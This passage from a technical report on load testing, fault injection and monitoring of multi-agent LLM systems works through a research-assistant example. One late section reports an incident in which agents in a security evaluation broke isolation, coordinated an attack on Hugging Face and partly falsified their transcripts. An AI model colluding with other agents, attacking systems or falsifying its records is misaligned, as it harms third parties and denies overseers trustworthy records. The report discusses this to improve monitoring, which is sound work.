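To test this explanation, Lu and colleagues did two more runs on the same setup, each with a burst of short sessions. In one run, they ended all the burst sessions after ten minutes, and service recovered within two minutes. In the other, they let the burst sessions finish on their own, which took up to 25 more minutes, and the backlog of ordinary sessions was still growing an hour later. Since the ordinary arrivals were identical in both runs, the leftover burst sessions must have kept the service from recovering.

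Returning to the usual load may not be enough for an overloaded system to recover. In a simulation of a larger deployment, Lu and colleagues began at half of the load that would overwhelm the system, then quadrupled it for ten minutes. Afterwards, the system recovered if they cut arrivals to 10% of the overwhelming load, but not if they cut them to 20%. Adding memory for a much larger cache let another simulated deployment recover from a doubling of arrivals at 19.5 sessions a minute instead of 9. Limiting how many sessions start also protects the ones already running, but it means making new users wait or turning some away.

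### Other measurements on model servers

Wang and colleagues found the same cache problem without a surge. They tested a coding agent with gpt-oss-120b on a server with two H100s. As they raised the load, the share of text found in the cache fell from 91% to below 4%. Going from 3.38 to 4.5 requests a minute increased the number of calls in progress by 83% but the server's text output by only 11%, so most of the extra calls were sharing the same capacity.

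Adding hardware increases output more when each run's calls go back to the copy of the model that already has its text in the cache. With four copies, this routing produced 3.61 times the output of one copy, while spreading calls evenly produced 2.26 times.

A small detail in an agent's instructions can matter as much. DeerFlow, a research application, put the current time at the start of its instructions, which changed the beginning of every prompt. As a result, the server could reuse less than 1% of the text. Removing the time raised the figure to about 30% at low load. The research assistant's developer could put the date at the end of the prompt instead.

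The slowest requests often came from agents that made no progress but kept calling models and tools. In the most extreme application, the slowest 5% of requests took at least 6.6 times as long as the median. DeerFlow, which limits the number of searches, and Magentic-One, whose lead agent stops stalled work, avoided this long tail. For some teams, a good stopping rule may therefore shorten the slowest requests more than a faster server would.

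### Scheduling a whole run as one job

Most model servers queue individual calls regardless of which run they belong to. A long run with dozens of calls can then repeatedly delay a run that needs only one more call. *Autellix* (2025) describes a scheduler, since renamed Agentix, that gives lower priority to runs that have already used a lot of the server's time. In the paper's small worked example, this cut waiting time from 18 units to 12.

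Parallel workers are another reason to schedule whole runs. *Justitia* (2025) points out that the user gets a result only when all the parallel parts have finished. In the heat-pump trace, for example, a faster Norwegian search would have saved no time.

Agents are hard to schedule because nobody knows in advance how long each one will take. *Presage* (2026) compares existing schedulers on a mix of 60% simple, 30% medium and 10% complex agents. Even the best of them, Agentix, had nearly twice the average completion time of an ideal scheduler given each agent's running time beforehand.

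Wang and colleagues found little benefit from a simpler rule, which serves calls from the earliest user request first. On the same recorded runs, it was less than 8% faster at best than serving calls in the order they arrived. The choice of recording mattered far more. With 100 requests in progress, one recording finished 720 to 910 seconds faster on average than two others of the same workload, because it happened to contain fewer long runs. A claim that a scheduler helps is therefore weak unless the schedulers were compared on identical recordings.

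### Public traces for generating load

Developers without enough traffic of their own can replay public traces. *The Storage View Of KV Cache* (2026) collects 11 sets of traces from chat, document search, coding agents and agents that use tools. The closest match to the research assistant is the Open Deep Research workload, in which a supervisor gives tasks to researchers that work in parallel. However, the traces come from a small model on a single GPU.

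TraceLab, another of the collections, contains about 357,000 requests from the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) uses coding-agent traces with recorded tool waits. One of the paper's datasets records when requests arrived and which blocks of text they shared. A developer could test a cache with this dataset but would need the text itself to test the quality of the answers.

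Coding agents are over-represented in such data. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) notes that the closest earlier studies covered only coding agents and benchmark tasks, so they missed the variety of agents that companies run. A few hundred traces from the research assistant's own trial users would probably represent its load better than millions of traces from programmers.

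### Breaking tools and messages on purpose

Standard benchmarks rarely inject faults. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) lists five well-known benchmarks that inject none, including τ-bench and SWE-bench. According to *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), tests of tool use generally assume that tools respond correctly and on time. A system can therefore score well on these benchmarks and still fail when a tool such as a search engine goes down.

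*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that injects faults at the same points where tracing software records spans, so the trace shows both the fault and everything that followed it. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Where the fault occurs | Faults the tool can inject | Test for the research assistant |
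|---|---|---|
| Message between agents | Delay, loss, shortened text | Cut off the German summary before its last paragraph |
| Tool call | Delay, timeout, missing tool, malformed result | Return an error page instead of search results |
| Model call | Delay, timeout, rate limit, network error, malformed answer | Refuse the writer's first call |

Faults that raise no error need a separate test. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a test that replaces a correct tool result with a plausible but wrong one. The research assistant's developer could replace the German figure with last year's and check whether any agent detects the error.

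The same paper fixes the schedule of faults in advance, so that every version of a system is tested under matching conditions. It sets the chance of a fault per tool step, which makes long tasks much harder than short ones. With a 10% chance at each step, 41% of five-step runs and 88% of 20-step runs have at least one fault. A developer should report both the chance per step and the share of runs with a fault, because readers could easily take "a 10% fault rate" to mean that one run in ten has a fault.

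Seyedghorban and colleagues used their tool to measure how much a one-second delay slows a whole run. They gave 30 programming tasks to two systems, five times under each condition. In a simple team of a planner and a coder, delaying the message between them added 1.3 seconds on average. In ChatDev, which has many more exchanges between agents, the same kind of delay added 59.2 seconds on average but a median of only 6.6, so a few runs must have slowed down much more than the rest. Ordinary variation also affects the measure, since any 30-second difference between two ChatDev runs counts as 30 times the injected delay.

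### Which arrangements withstand a faulty member

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), Huang, Zhou and colleagues made one agent in a team unreliable without telling the others. They either rewrote its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes, or inserted errors directly into its messages. They tested six systems on programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

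Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, damaged the messages between agents without changing the agents themselves. They dropped, delayed, shortened or altered messages, or replaced them with old ones. They tested three newer models, the largest of them DeepSeek V4 Flash, on 100 tasks such as managing a website and repairing software.

The two experiments seem to disagree about which arrangement is best, but they use the same names for different structures.

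| Experiment | Name | How the agents are connected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Hierarchical | A judge or critic sees the work of several agents | Performance fell by 5.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | Flat | Agents send messages to one another in both directions | Performance fell by 10.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | Performance fell by 23.7% |
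| Zhou and colleagues | Flat | A chain, with a second path from the worker to the deciding agent | 53.0% of faulted runs succeeded |
| Zhou and colleagues | Sequential | A chain with one path | 3.3% succeeded |
| Zhou and colleagues | Hierarchical | A supervisor with one worker | 3.2% succeeded |

In both experiments, the teams that coped best had a second source of the information. Huang and colleagues attribute their result to the judge's access to several versions of an answer. The supervisor in the later study had only one worker, so nothing could replace a lost message. Having a second source probably matters much more than whether the top agent is called a judge or a supervisor. *ResMAS* (2026) found that teams withstood random agent failures better as the number of agents and links between them grew, which fits this explanation.

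The 53.0% figure overstates the general value of a second path, because five of the six kinds of fault in the main experiment affected the worker's evidence on its way to the next agent, and the second path carried an undamaged copy. The second path raised success by about 66 percentage points when a message to the next agent was lost, but by less than one point when the fault occurred before the worker had produced its evidence. In a separate test in which the fault affected every path, none of the 18 runs succeeded.

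Agents without a second path can sometimes recover from losing information if they can still look again. In website-management tasks, Zhou and colleagues removed a tool result from 110 runs of the two arrangements without a second path. The agents later fetched another table in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs in which the agents did not fetch another table failed. Every run also failed when information was lost at the final handoff, after the agents had finished browsing.

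On a set of faults common to all the systems, switching models rescued at most 4.5% of failed runs, while adding the second path rescued 19.3% to 27.0%. Model quality may still matter, because the three models tested were all mid-sized or efficient ones and had little chance to fetch missing evidence themselves.

Incomplete messages were the hardest faults to notice. Among failures with complete records, 76.2% of those caused by partly missing content raised no immediate alarm, compared with 26.3% of those caused by altered content and none of those caused by a lost final message. The German summary without its footnote is an example. It reads like a finished summary, so nothing about it would make the software reject it.

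### Matching the protection to the fault

Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of protection. The first resent lost messages and removed duplicates. Resending recovers a lost message but does not correct a wrong figure in it. The second checked whether messages contained the required evidence and fetched the evidence again if it was missing.

Resending raised success from 0% to 100% for lost and duplicated messages. Checking the evidence raised it from 55.6% to 100% for incomplete messages, and from 50% to 100% when the evidence belonged to the wrong item. Neither method repaired the failures that the other did. These perfect scores come from tasks where a good copy of the evidence was always available, so they show what is possible but don't predict results in live use.

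Huang and colleagues instructed each agent to challenge the messages it received, and added another agent to inspect and correct messages. Together, these changes recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two weakest systems. Performance had fallen most in programming, by 22.6%, where tests can expose mistakes. It had fallen by only 4.7% in translation, partly because a small error has less effect on the score.

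The research assistant has one worker per country, so it has no second source for the German figure. Its citation checker would probably catch a wrong number by fetching the cited page again. To catch missing context such as the footnote, code could reject any summary that lacks the figure's year, its definition or the original passage. When a decision involves a lot of money, the lead agent could also give the same brief to a second worker that uses different sources.

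### How far test conditions resemble live use

The public recordings resemble production traffic in some ways. In Zheng and colleagues' data, the median request had about 70,000 input tokens and 188 output tokens, and the server had already processed 98.1% of the input. The coding agents recorded by Lu and colleagues had shorter inputs, about 25,600 tokens, but 98.2% of that text was repeated, and their outputs were similar in length.

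Fan-out is less common overall than in the research applications. On Zheng and colleagues' platform, only 0.225% of pairs of model requests that branched from the same earlier step overlapped in time. This is an average over office work, coding and many other jobs, so it does not contradict the bursts from Open Deep Research. Developers should check start times in their own traces before deciding how sharp to make the test's bursts.

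Surges of a realistic size can be dangerous, mainly when the system is already busy. In two production traces from Alibaba, the busiest ten minutes exceeded the hourly average by 16% to 49%. The doubling that disabled Lu and colleagues' server was larger, but in their simulations, increases of 25% to 50% were enough when the system was already close to its limit.

Test runs usually finish without pausing, but production sessions can wait for minutes or hours while a user thinks. Chang and colleagues found that these waiting sessions keep their memory and files. A load test should therefore include users who read the heat-pump report, leave, and return an hour later with another question.

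The fault experiments are further from live use. They damage messages in every faulted run, usually one message or one agent at a time, so their success rates do not predict how often a live system will fail. Real faults are rarer but may occur together. If all three workers depend on one search engine, an outage stops all of them, and a second worker for Germany would not help. Overload can also cause faults, because slow calls time out and the agents try again. The most informative test of the research assistant may be to make the search engine fail for two minutes during a surge, restore it, and measure how long the reports take to become sound again.

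## Monitoring systems in live use

In live use, people ask things that nobody tested, websites change, and a provider may update the model behind an agent. The developer does not choose these conditions, unlike the requests, surges and faults in a load test. Online evaluation means grading the runs made for live users. Drift is a change over time in a live system's inputs or behaviour that its tests did not cover.

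*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, collects difficulties from three workshops and 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure provides steady service, how people interact with it, its security, its compliance with rules, and its large-scale effects. It concludes that tested methods, and even common terms, are still at an early stage.

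None of the six categories specifically covers how the agents in one system interact. The research assistant's developer needs to monitor these interactions as well as service health and the quality of results.

| What to watch | What to record | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Service health | Errors, response times, cost | Is the assistant running normally? |
| Quality of results | Grades for a sample of reports, users' corrections, abandoned requests | Are the reports sound and useful? |
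| Interaction between agents | Loops, repeated work, ignored results, unexpected messages | Are the agents working together as designed? |

### A run that looks healthy

Suppose a user asks the research assistant what grants Norway, Germany and France offer for home heat pumps this year. The worker researching France returns last year's grant. The citation checker notices the date and asks the writer to correct the grant, but the writer sends back the same draft. The checker repeats its request and gets the same result. This reaches the developer's limit of two correction requests, so the software sends the user the report with the outdated French grant.

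| Measure | Usual range | This run |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 0 | 0 |
| Response time | 240–400 s | 330 s |
| Cost | $0.30–0.60 | $0.47 |
| Corrections that the writer ignored | 0 | 2 |
| Identical drafts in a row | 1 | 3 |

Every model call succeeded, and the two extra rounds were short, so service health looks normal. In an account published by the cloud-software foundation CNCF, developers who run agents in production recommend an alert when one session costs several times the agent's recent average. Such an alert can catch long loops but would have missed this one. They also recommend hard limits as the first defence, since a fast loop can use up a budget before anyone reads an alert. The limit stopped the loop here, but the faulty report still went through.

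Common agent software uses simple limits. According to *The cognitive companion* (2026), LangGraph stops an agent after 25 steps by default, AutoGen lets developers set limits on messages and tokens, and OpenHands uses fixed rules to detect five patterns of stagnation. A rule against identical drafts would have caught the heat-pump loop, but would have missed it if the writer had changed a few words each time. A better check would test whether the French date had changed after the correction.

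A monitor that reads one agent's work at a time could also miss the problem, because the writer's draft reads well and the checker did its job. *AgentStop* (2026), which describes a tool for stopping agents early, raises the same concern about giving each agent its own monitor. The developer needs checks that compare agents. Code can count pages that several workers opened, find briefs that the lead agent sent twice, and list figures that a worker returned but the outline left out. It can also raise an alarm when two agents exchange messages even though the design gives them no reason to.

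Where possible, these checks should use records from the software around the agents. As *Agent System Operations* (2026) points out, agents can produce part of the monitoring data, so the data may contain their mistakes. For example, if the checker writes "correction made", that claim should be tested against the draft.

### Judging quality without the right answer

Code can check some things in every live report, such as whether its links open. Pydantic, which sells a monitoring service, suggests running cheap checks on every request and an LLM judge on 1% of them. The judge needs to be validated against human graders, just as it would in an eval suite. But live requests come without reference answers, and Rao and colleagues report that correct labels are often late, expensive or unavailable. For example, a statistics office may publish a final count months after the user asked for it.

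Users' behaviour provides indirect evidence of how well a system is working. *Signals* (Chen, Hafeez and Paracha, 2026) describes detectors that need no model calls. They check conversations for corrections, rephrased requests, repetitive replies, requests for a human, abandonment and thanks, and tool records for failed calls and loops.

These signals are ambiguous. A user who leaves after reading one paragraph may have found the answer or given up. One participant in the NIST workshops warned that pop-up surveys mostly get answers from unhappy people. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors will miss a fluent, ordinary-looking run that gives a false answer. User feedback may miss it too, since a user who believes the answer about the outdated French grant has no reason to complain.

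Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, argues that companies keep usage data too separate from quality data. An agent can pass every benchmark and still lose its users, and monitoring software then records the falling use without connecting it to the quality scores or explaining it. Dashboards that count active users show how many people opened a tool but not whether it changed their work. Young cites usage data on more than 120,000 workers from the company ActivTrak. Of those who used AI tools, 82% kept using them from one quarter to the next, but only about 2% had made them a consistent part of their work.

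Looking at quality alone can even make a loss of users look like progress. Suppose the research assistant gets 800 single-country questions a day, with 90% sound reports, and 200 comparisons, with 50% sound. Overall, 82% of reports are sound. If half of the people who ask for comparisons give up, the figure becomes

(800 × 0.90 + 100 × 0.50) / 900 ≈ 86%

No report has improved. A developer who tracks both usage and quality for each kind of request would see that the assistant is losing the users it serves worst.

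Young also proposes a method for diagnosing failed adoption. The method divides users' progress into five stages, from noticing a tool to building work around it, and defines each stage by thresholds in the usage data. It measures only teams or other groups, partly so that employees do not feel watched. Young's software could distinguish a healthy group from five types of failed adoption, but only in synthetic data, and Young presents the thresholds as proposals that still need testing on real users. The case for joining the two kinds of data does not depend on these thresholds.

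### Random samples and targeted samples

Nobody can read 100,000 runs a day, so the developer has to choose which ones to read. A random sample gives every run the same chance of selection, so it can be used to estimate how often something happens. A targeted sample contains runs that look suspicious, so it finds more faults for the same effort. *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) compares one random method with four others.

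| Method | Example for the research assistant | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any 200 of today's runs | Rare faults |
| Clustering | A few runs from each group of similar requests | Differences that the grouping ignores |
| Extreme values | The slowest runs, or those with the most searches | Faults in runs of ordinary length |
| Classifier | Reports that an LLM judge marks as doubtful | Faults that the judge does not recognise |
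| User feedback | Runs that users complained about | Faults that users do not notice or report |

Husain and Shankar advise including some random runs in every batch, because the other methods mostly look for problems that somebody has already thought of.

Chen and colleagues compared three ways of choosing runs from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. They drew 100 runs by each method, and three experts judged all 300 without knowing how each had been chosen. The experts called a run informative if it gave a developer enough evidence to support at least one plausible idea for improving the agent.

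| How the runs were chosen | Informative runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54% | 37% |
| At least ten messages from the user | 74% | 70% |
| Signals such as corrections and loops | 82% | 52% |

Both targeted methods found more informative runs than random sampling, though the difference between the two methods could be chance. Part of the advantage came from selecting more failures, but when Chen and colleagues adjusted for this, the signals still led by 78% to 54%. The customers were simulated, so real complaints and departures may be more or less useful as signals.

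The last column shows why developers should not estimate failure rates from targeted samples. Only the random sample gives a fair estimate of the failure rate among all runs, which is 37%. A developer who used the long conversations instead would estimate 70%.

The two samples work well in sequence. The developer might read 50 suspicious runs, notice that the writer sometimes ignores the checker, and then count how often this happens in a random sample. *Insights Generator* (2026) describes a team of agents that searches large collections of traces for patterns. It similarly says that reading a few runs can suggest an explanation but cannot confirm it at scale.

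### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the research assistant handles 100,000 runs a day, and 100 of them fail seriously. An alarm catches 95% of these failures and wrongly flags 2% of the other runs.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious failures | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other runs | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

The alarm's precision, which is the share of its warnings that are correct, is

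95 / (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%

About 21 of every 22 warnings are false, even though the alarm goes off in only 2% of runs without a serious failure. Serious failures are so rare that false warnings far outnumber true ones. At five minutes per warning, reviewing one day's warnings takes 174 hours.

The alarm's precision depends on how common failures are, as with the failure labels from annotated traces. On a benchmark where half of the runs fail, the same alarm would have a precision of about 98%.

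In this example, "false-positive rate" could mean the 2% of other runs that set off an alarm or, in looser use, the 95% of alarms that are false. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) warns against comparing false-positive percentages from alerts in live use with those from benchmark tasks, because they have different denominators.

A second check can help. If it confirms 90% of the real failures and 5% of the false alarms, about 86 real failures and 100 false alarms remain each day, so nearly half of the remaining warnings are correct. This assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently, but two LLM judges may both misread the same well-written report.

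The alarm also makes it easy to mix flagged runs with randomly sampled ones. Suppose the developer reads 200 flagged runs and finds nine serious failures, then finds one more in a random sample of 1,000. Pooling them gives 10 failures in 1,200 runs, or 0.83%, more than eight times the 0.1% rate in the random sample. The developer should keep the two results separate, or weight each run by the inverse of its probability of being chosen.

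Random samples can miss rare failures. If 0.1% of runs fail seriously, a sample of 1,000 runs would contain no serious failures 37% of the time (0.999^1,000). Finding none would still be consistent with a failure rate of 0.3%, or 300 serious failures a day. The five failures that the alarm misses are even harder to find, because they are among 97,907 unflagged runs. To measure the alarm's catch rate, the developer can feed it known bad reports, including new kinds that weren't used to build it.

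The response to an alarm should depend on how strong the evidence is. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* notes that automatic blocking can interrupt legitimate work, while a late response can let harm continue. Blocking every flagged run here would prevent 95 failures but also stop 1,998 other runs, so a second check before the report goes out is more reasonable. But if a worker tries to open a private file without permission, the software can block that action at once because it clearly breaks a rule.

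### Warnings while a run is in progress

A warning during a run could save money as well as prevent a bad report. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, using a team of three agents. An orchestrator chose the next action, a search agent found and summarised sources, and an execution agent processed files and ran calculations. The agents made one attempt at each of 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, with at most eight orchestrator steps per question.

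Software raised warnings when the team of agents repeated actions, stopped finding new information, lacked evidence or had several tool failures in a row. The team produced a usable answer in 98 runs and failed to do so in 67. Of the failed runs, 56 had at least one warning, and those 56 used an average of 58.1% of their tokens after the first warning.

The 58.1% is the most that stopping at the first warning could have saved in those runs. Stopping would also have cut short some usable runs, since the published counts imply that 27 of the 98 had a warning too. In one of them, the execution agent failed three times, but the team still gave an answer well supported by its sources. If the warnings worked equally well in a service where 2% of runs fail, only about 6% of the runs with a warning would fail. Li and colleagues therefore treat a warning as a reason to change course, not as an automatic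 stop.

An answer counted as "usable" if the orchestrator had marked its final response that way, whether or not it was correct. When a model compared 30 of these answers with the reference answers, it judged only 12 correct. The warnings mostly detected teams that got stuck, so they offer little protection against false answers stated confidently.

Li and colleagues then piloted a response to the warnings on ten questions of medium difficulty. The agents had to vary their search after a loop warning and open a source after a warning about missing evidence. Eight runs produced usable answers. The only warned run that failed used 30.4% of its tokens after the first warning, compared with 63.8% for warned failures in the main experiment, but a single run is no evidence of a general reduction in token use.

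*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on early prediction itself by showing how a predictor can score well without using any information from the run. Researchers usually score predictors with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

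In one example, an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other only once. A predictor that gives every attempt at the hard task a high risk score and every attempt at the easy task a low one has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs. Among attempts at the same task, its AUROC is 0.50, because it gives them all the same score.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared repeated attempts at the same task, mainly by single coding agents. Reported scores for published predictors were 0.85 to 0.94 across mixed tasks, but early monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55 within one task. On one large set of runs, the score rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty, but on another it stayed near 0.50 throughout. In simulations, stopping runs early solved more tasks for the same number of tokens only when a monitor scored about 0.84 to 0.93 within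 a task.

These predictors can still help a developer decide how to allocate tokens. If the research assistant usually fails on questions about unpublished figures, it can warn the user or set a lower budget before any worker starts searching. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) argues that a monitor which only recognises hard tasks, and stops them after 20,000 tokens, does no more than a filter could have done before the run without using those tokens.

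Several studies report better results, but most do not show whether a monitor can recognise a bad run of an ordinary task. *BAGEN* (2026) stopped runs when the model predicted that it could not finish. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. However, the model may only have recognised impossible tasks. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) offers better evidence because its monitor trained partly on successful and failed attempts at the same task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report that the monitor cut token use by 14.6% to 20.4% while wrongly stopping 5% of successful runs. It also restarted the runs it stopped, so the task could still succeed after a false alarm.

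*Dream2Discern* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a weighted accuracy above 90% on two sets of recorded multi-agent runs, but that score does not show how much the monitor learned from the difficulty of the tasks. The researchers also changed an action or a tool's response in recorded failures and let the agents continue. Of the continuations they could verify, 85.7% succeeded. Some might have succeeded without the change, as happened in the placebo tests of Canale and Soulis, but either way the failures were not inevitable, which is a reason not to give up on a run too soon.

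The research assistant could sensibly respond to an early warning with a change of plan that takes little extra work. For example, after two searches with no new information, the lead agent could send the worker to a different source. Fixed limits on steps and cost should remain, because they don't depend on a prediction.

### Detecting drift

Participants in the NIST workshops asked how to tell when a model has become stale. This is hard partly because several things can change at once. The research assistant's developer can tell these changes apart by recording the version of every model, instruction and tool in the trace, and by running the same 100 test tasks every day alongside the live traffic. Half of these tasks could use saved pages and the other half the real web.

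| What changed | Likely signs | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Grades, tokens or the number of searches shift on many kinds of request, including tasks with saved pages | Run the same tasks on the old model, if it is still available |
| A tool or website | Tasks on the real web get worse, but those with saved pages do not | Repeat old tool calls and compare the results with the recorded ones |
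| The users | The mix of requests shifts, but the daily tasks score as before | Compare live grades separately for each kind of request |

A change in the mix of requests can look like a fault. Suppose 90% of single-country reports and 70% of comparisons are sound. If half the requests are comparisons, 80% of all reports are sound. If comparisons grow to 80% of requests, that figure falls to 74%, even though the assistant does each task as well as before. The developer may still want to act, since more users now get a faulty report, but rolling back the latest software change would not help.

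Detecting a small change in quality takes a large sample. If the developer grades 1,000 random runs a week and about 80% are sound, the share of sound runs has to differ by about 3.5 percentage points between two weeks before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Changes often show up sooner in behaviour than in grades, because code can count searches, tokens and ignored corrections in every run. A shift in these counts doesn't necessarily mean that quality has fallen, so the developer should grade more runs to find out.

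Watching more measures produces more false alarms. With 20 measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm per day, the developer can expect one false alarm a day. Responding only when the same measure raises an alarm two days in a row reduces this to one every 20 days, if the days are independent, but delays the response to a real change by a day.

The judge can drift too. If its provider updates the model, grades may rise or fall while the reports stay the same. Regrading a fixed set of reports that people have already graded will reveal this.

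Users also adapt to the system. One workshop participant asked how to document changes in people's behaviour as they use an AI system. If the assistant's users learn to add "use the same definition for every country" to their requests, the share of sound comparisons will rise, but new users will still get faulty ones. Comparing the results of new and experienced users would show this difference.

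Rao and colleagues list the timing of checks as an open question, including whether they should follow events or a fixed schedule. For the research assistant, doing both makes sense. A known change of model or tool should prompt an immediate check, and regular checks can find unannounced changes.

### Turning a live failure into a test

A live failure is useful for future testing only if the developer can recreate it. For the outdated French grant, the developer first saves the trace, the pages the workers read and the versions of all the software before any of them change. Someone then confirms that the report was wrong and removes the user's personal details.

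Next, the developer looks for the smallest test that still reproduces the fault. Here it needs only the writer, a draft with last year's grant, and the checker's correction. The test passes if the next draft contains the new grant. Since the writer may ignore corrections only some of the time, the developer should run the test perhaps 20 times each on the old and repaired versions and compare how often it fails.

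A second test should run the whole assistant on the saved pages, because the writer may use a correction given in isolation but fail to use it when the draft is long. The pass condition should cover the general problem, because a writer that had merely been given the figure for this year's French grant would pass a test that checked only for that figure.

The developer can then search older runs for the same pattern to find other users who may need a corrected report, and count how often it appears in the random samples to estimate how common the fault is. After the repair, the count of ignored corrections should stay on the dashboard, in case the fault returns in a form that the test does not cover.

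### Looking across runs and protecting the records

All the monitoring described so far relies on each run being separate and its record being accurate. Neither condition held in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI security evaluation attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

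The agents were taking a test, but the incident has two lessons for live systems. The first is that a monitor has to analyse runs together. A reviewer who reads one transcript at a time may see a single agent break a rule without realising that hundreds of others are working on the same plan. For the research assistant, software could track which runs write to and read from shared storage, and raise an alarm when runs for two unrelated users exchange anything. It could also look for the same unusual text or action across many runs.

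The second lesson is that the records need protection. METR found that about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined were partly falsified. The falsification it saw was small, but it could not rule out having missed more extensive cases, which would be harder to detect. All these transcripts came from agents that had joined the exchange, so the 7% does not apply to the tens of thousands of agents in the whole evaluation.

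If a transcript has been falsified, an alarm based on it alone will respond to events that did not happen as recorded. In live use, the developer should therefore routinely compare transcripts with records that the agents cannot change, such as the page server's logs. A mismatch justifies an alarm even if the agents' report looks sound.

Reading so many records after the fact is also difficult. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used roughly $400,000 worth of model calls. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The investigators' automatic search for falsified records also missed some cases they already knew about. Simple counts collected during the runs, such as how many supposedly separate agents are using one shared resource, would give a later investigation a much smaller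 set of records to start from.

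## Surveys and company accounts of evaluation and release practice

Most public evidence on how companies test and release agents comes from surveys and the companies' own accounts. These sources describe what teams do but rarely compare it with an alternative, so they seldom establish whether it works.

Jarmak's review of coding agents sorts evidence into four grades. Each grade applies to a particular claim, so the same source can be strong evidence for one claim and weak evidence for another. The examples in the table are invented, and all concern the claim that a gradual release of the research assistant protects users from bad reports.

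| Grade | What earns it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | A controlled comparison of exactly that claim, a validated benchmark result or an equally specific measurement | Releases assigned at random to go out gradually gave users fewer bad reports than releases that went out at once |
| Directional | Support for a mechanism or the direction of an effect, but not for its size or the whole recommendation | A gradual release exposed a fault that researchers had planted |
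| Corroborating | Case reports, practitioners' accounts or observations that agree | Five companies report that gradual release saved them from an outage |
| Null or conflicting | A result that lacks the expected effect or limits another claim | Gradual and immediate releases gave users equally many bad reports |

Practitioners' accounts usually count as corroborating evidence, which makes a claim plausible but doesn't show how common something is. Several pages about one incident count as a single source. Jarmak assigned all the grades alone and reports no measure of agreement with other readers, so another expert might grade some claims differently.

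### What deployed teams reported in 2025

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied agents in live use between April and November 2025. They interviewed 20 teams and received 306 responses to an online survey, 86 of which described systems in production or in a pilot.

Only 31 of those 86 respondents answered the question about evaluation methods. Of these, 74% used human checking, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used fixed rules. The gap between judges and rules is three respondents, and even if the 31 were a random sample, the margin of error on the 74% would be about 15 percentage points. Respondents could choose several methods, so the 74% includes everyone who used human checking, whether or not they relied on it most. The paper's abstract nevertheless says that 74% "depend primarily" on human evaluation.

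Every interviewed team that used an LLM judge combined it with human review. The judge gave each response a confidence score, and experts checked the low-scoring responses and a random share of the high-scoring ones. The random checks would matter for the research assistant, because a judge could give a high score to a well-written but false comparison of heat pumps.

Of the 20 interviewed teams, 15 had no formal benchmark, which Pan and colleagues define as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. These teams relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give two versions to different users and compare the results. Of the other five teams, one built its benchmark from scratch with expert labels, and four assembled theirs from material such as old test cases, logs and support tickets.

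The teams had practical reasons for not using benchmarks. Regulated fields lacked public data, and collecting and labelling examples could take months. A company that customises its agent for each client would need a new benchmark each time. Some mistakes are also discovered late, as when an AI agent for insurance makes an error that leads to a financial loss or delays a patient's approval. These reasons explain why benchmarks are rare, but they don't show that teams can safely do without them.

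Most of the systems had little independence. Of 60 respondents, 68% reported that their systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% reported fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interviews, the agents followed a workflow that developers had defined in advance. Many of the systems were not multi-agent, and some were single agents that used tools to look up information. The research assistant, which makes dozens of calls before anyone sees a result, would have been unusual in this group.

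The sample also limits how far the percentages generalise. Pan and colleagues began with teams in their professional network and found others through contacts and events. Company policy determined who could talk to them, and most interviewed teams were in the Americas. The researchers received gifts from 13 companies, including Amazon, Google and IBM, although the interviewers had no ties to the organisations they interviewed. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

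The main results are also limited to deployed systems. If teams whose projects failed used human checking just as often, its popularity among deployed systems would not show whether it helped.

### Newer surveys and their sponsors

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* is slightly newer and much larger, with 1,340 responses from a two-week survey that ended on 2 December 2025. LangChain sells LangSmith, a product for observing and evaluating agents, so it benefits if readers conclude that their agents need more observation and evaluation.

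| | Pan and colleagues | LangChain |
|---|---|---|
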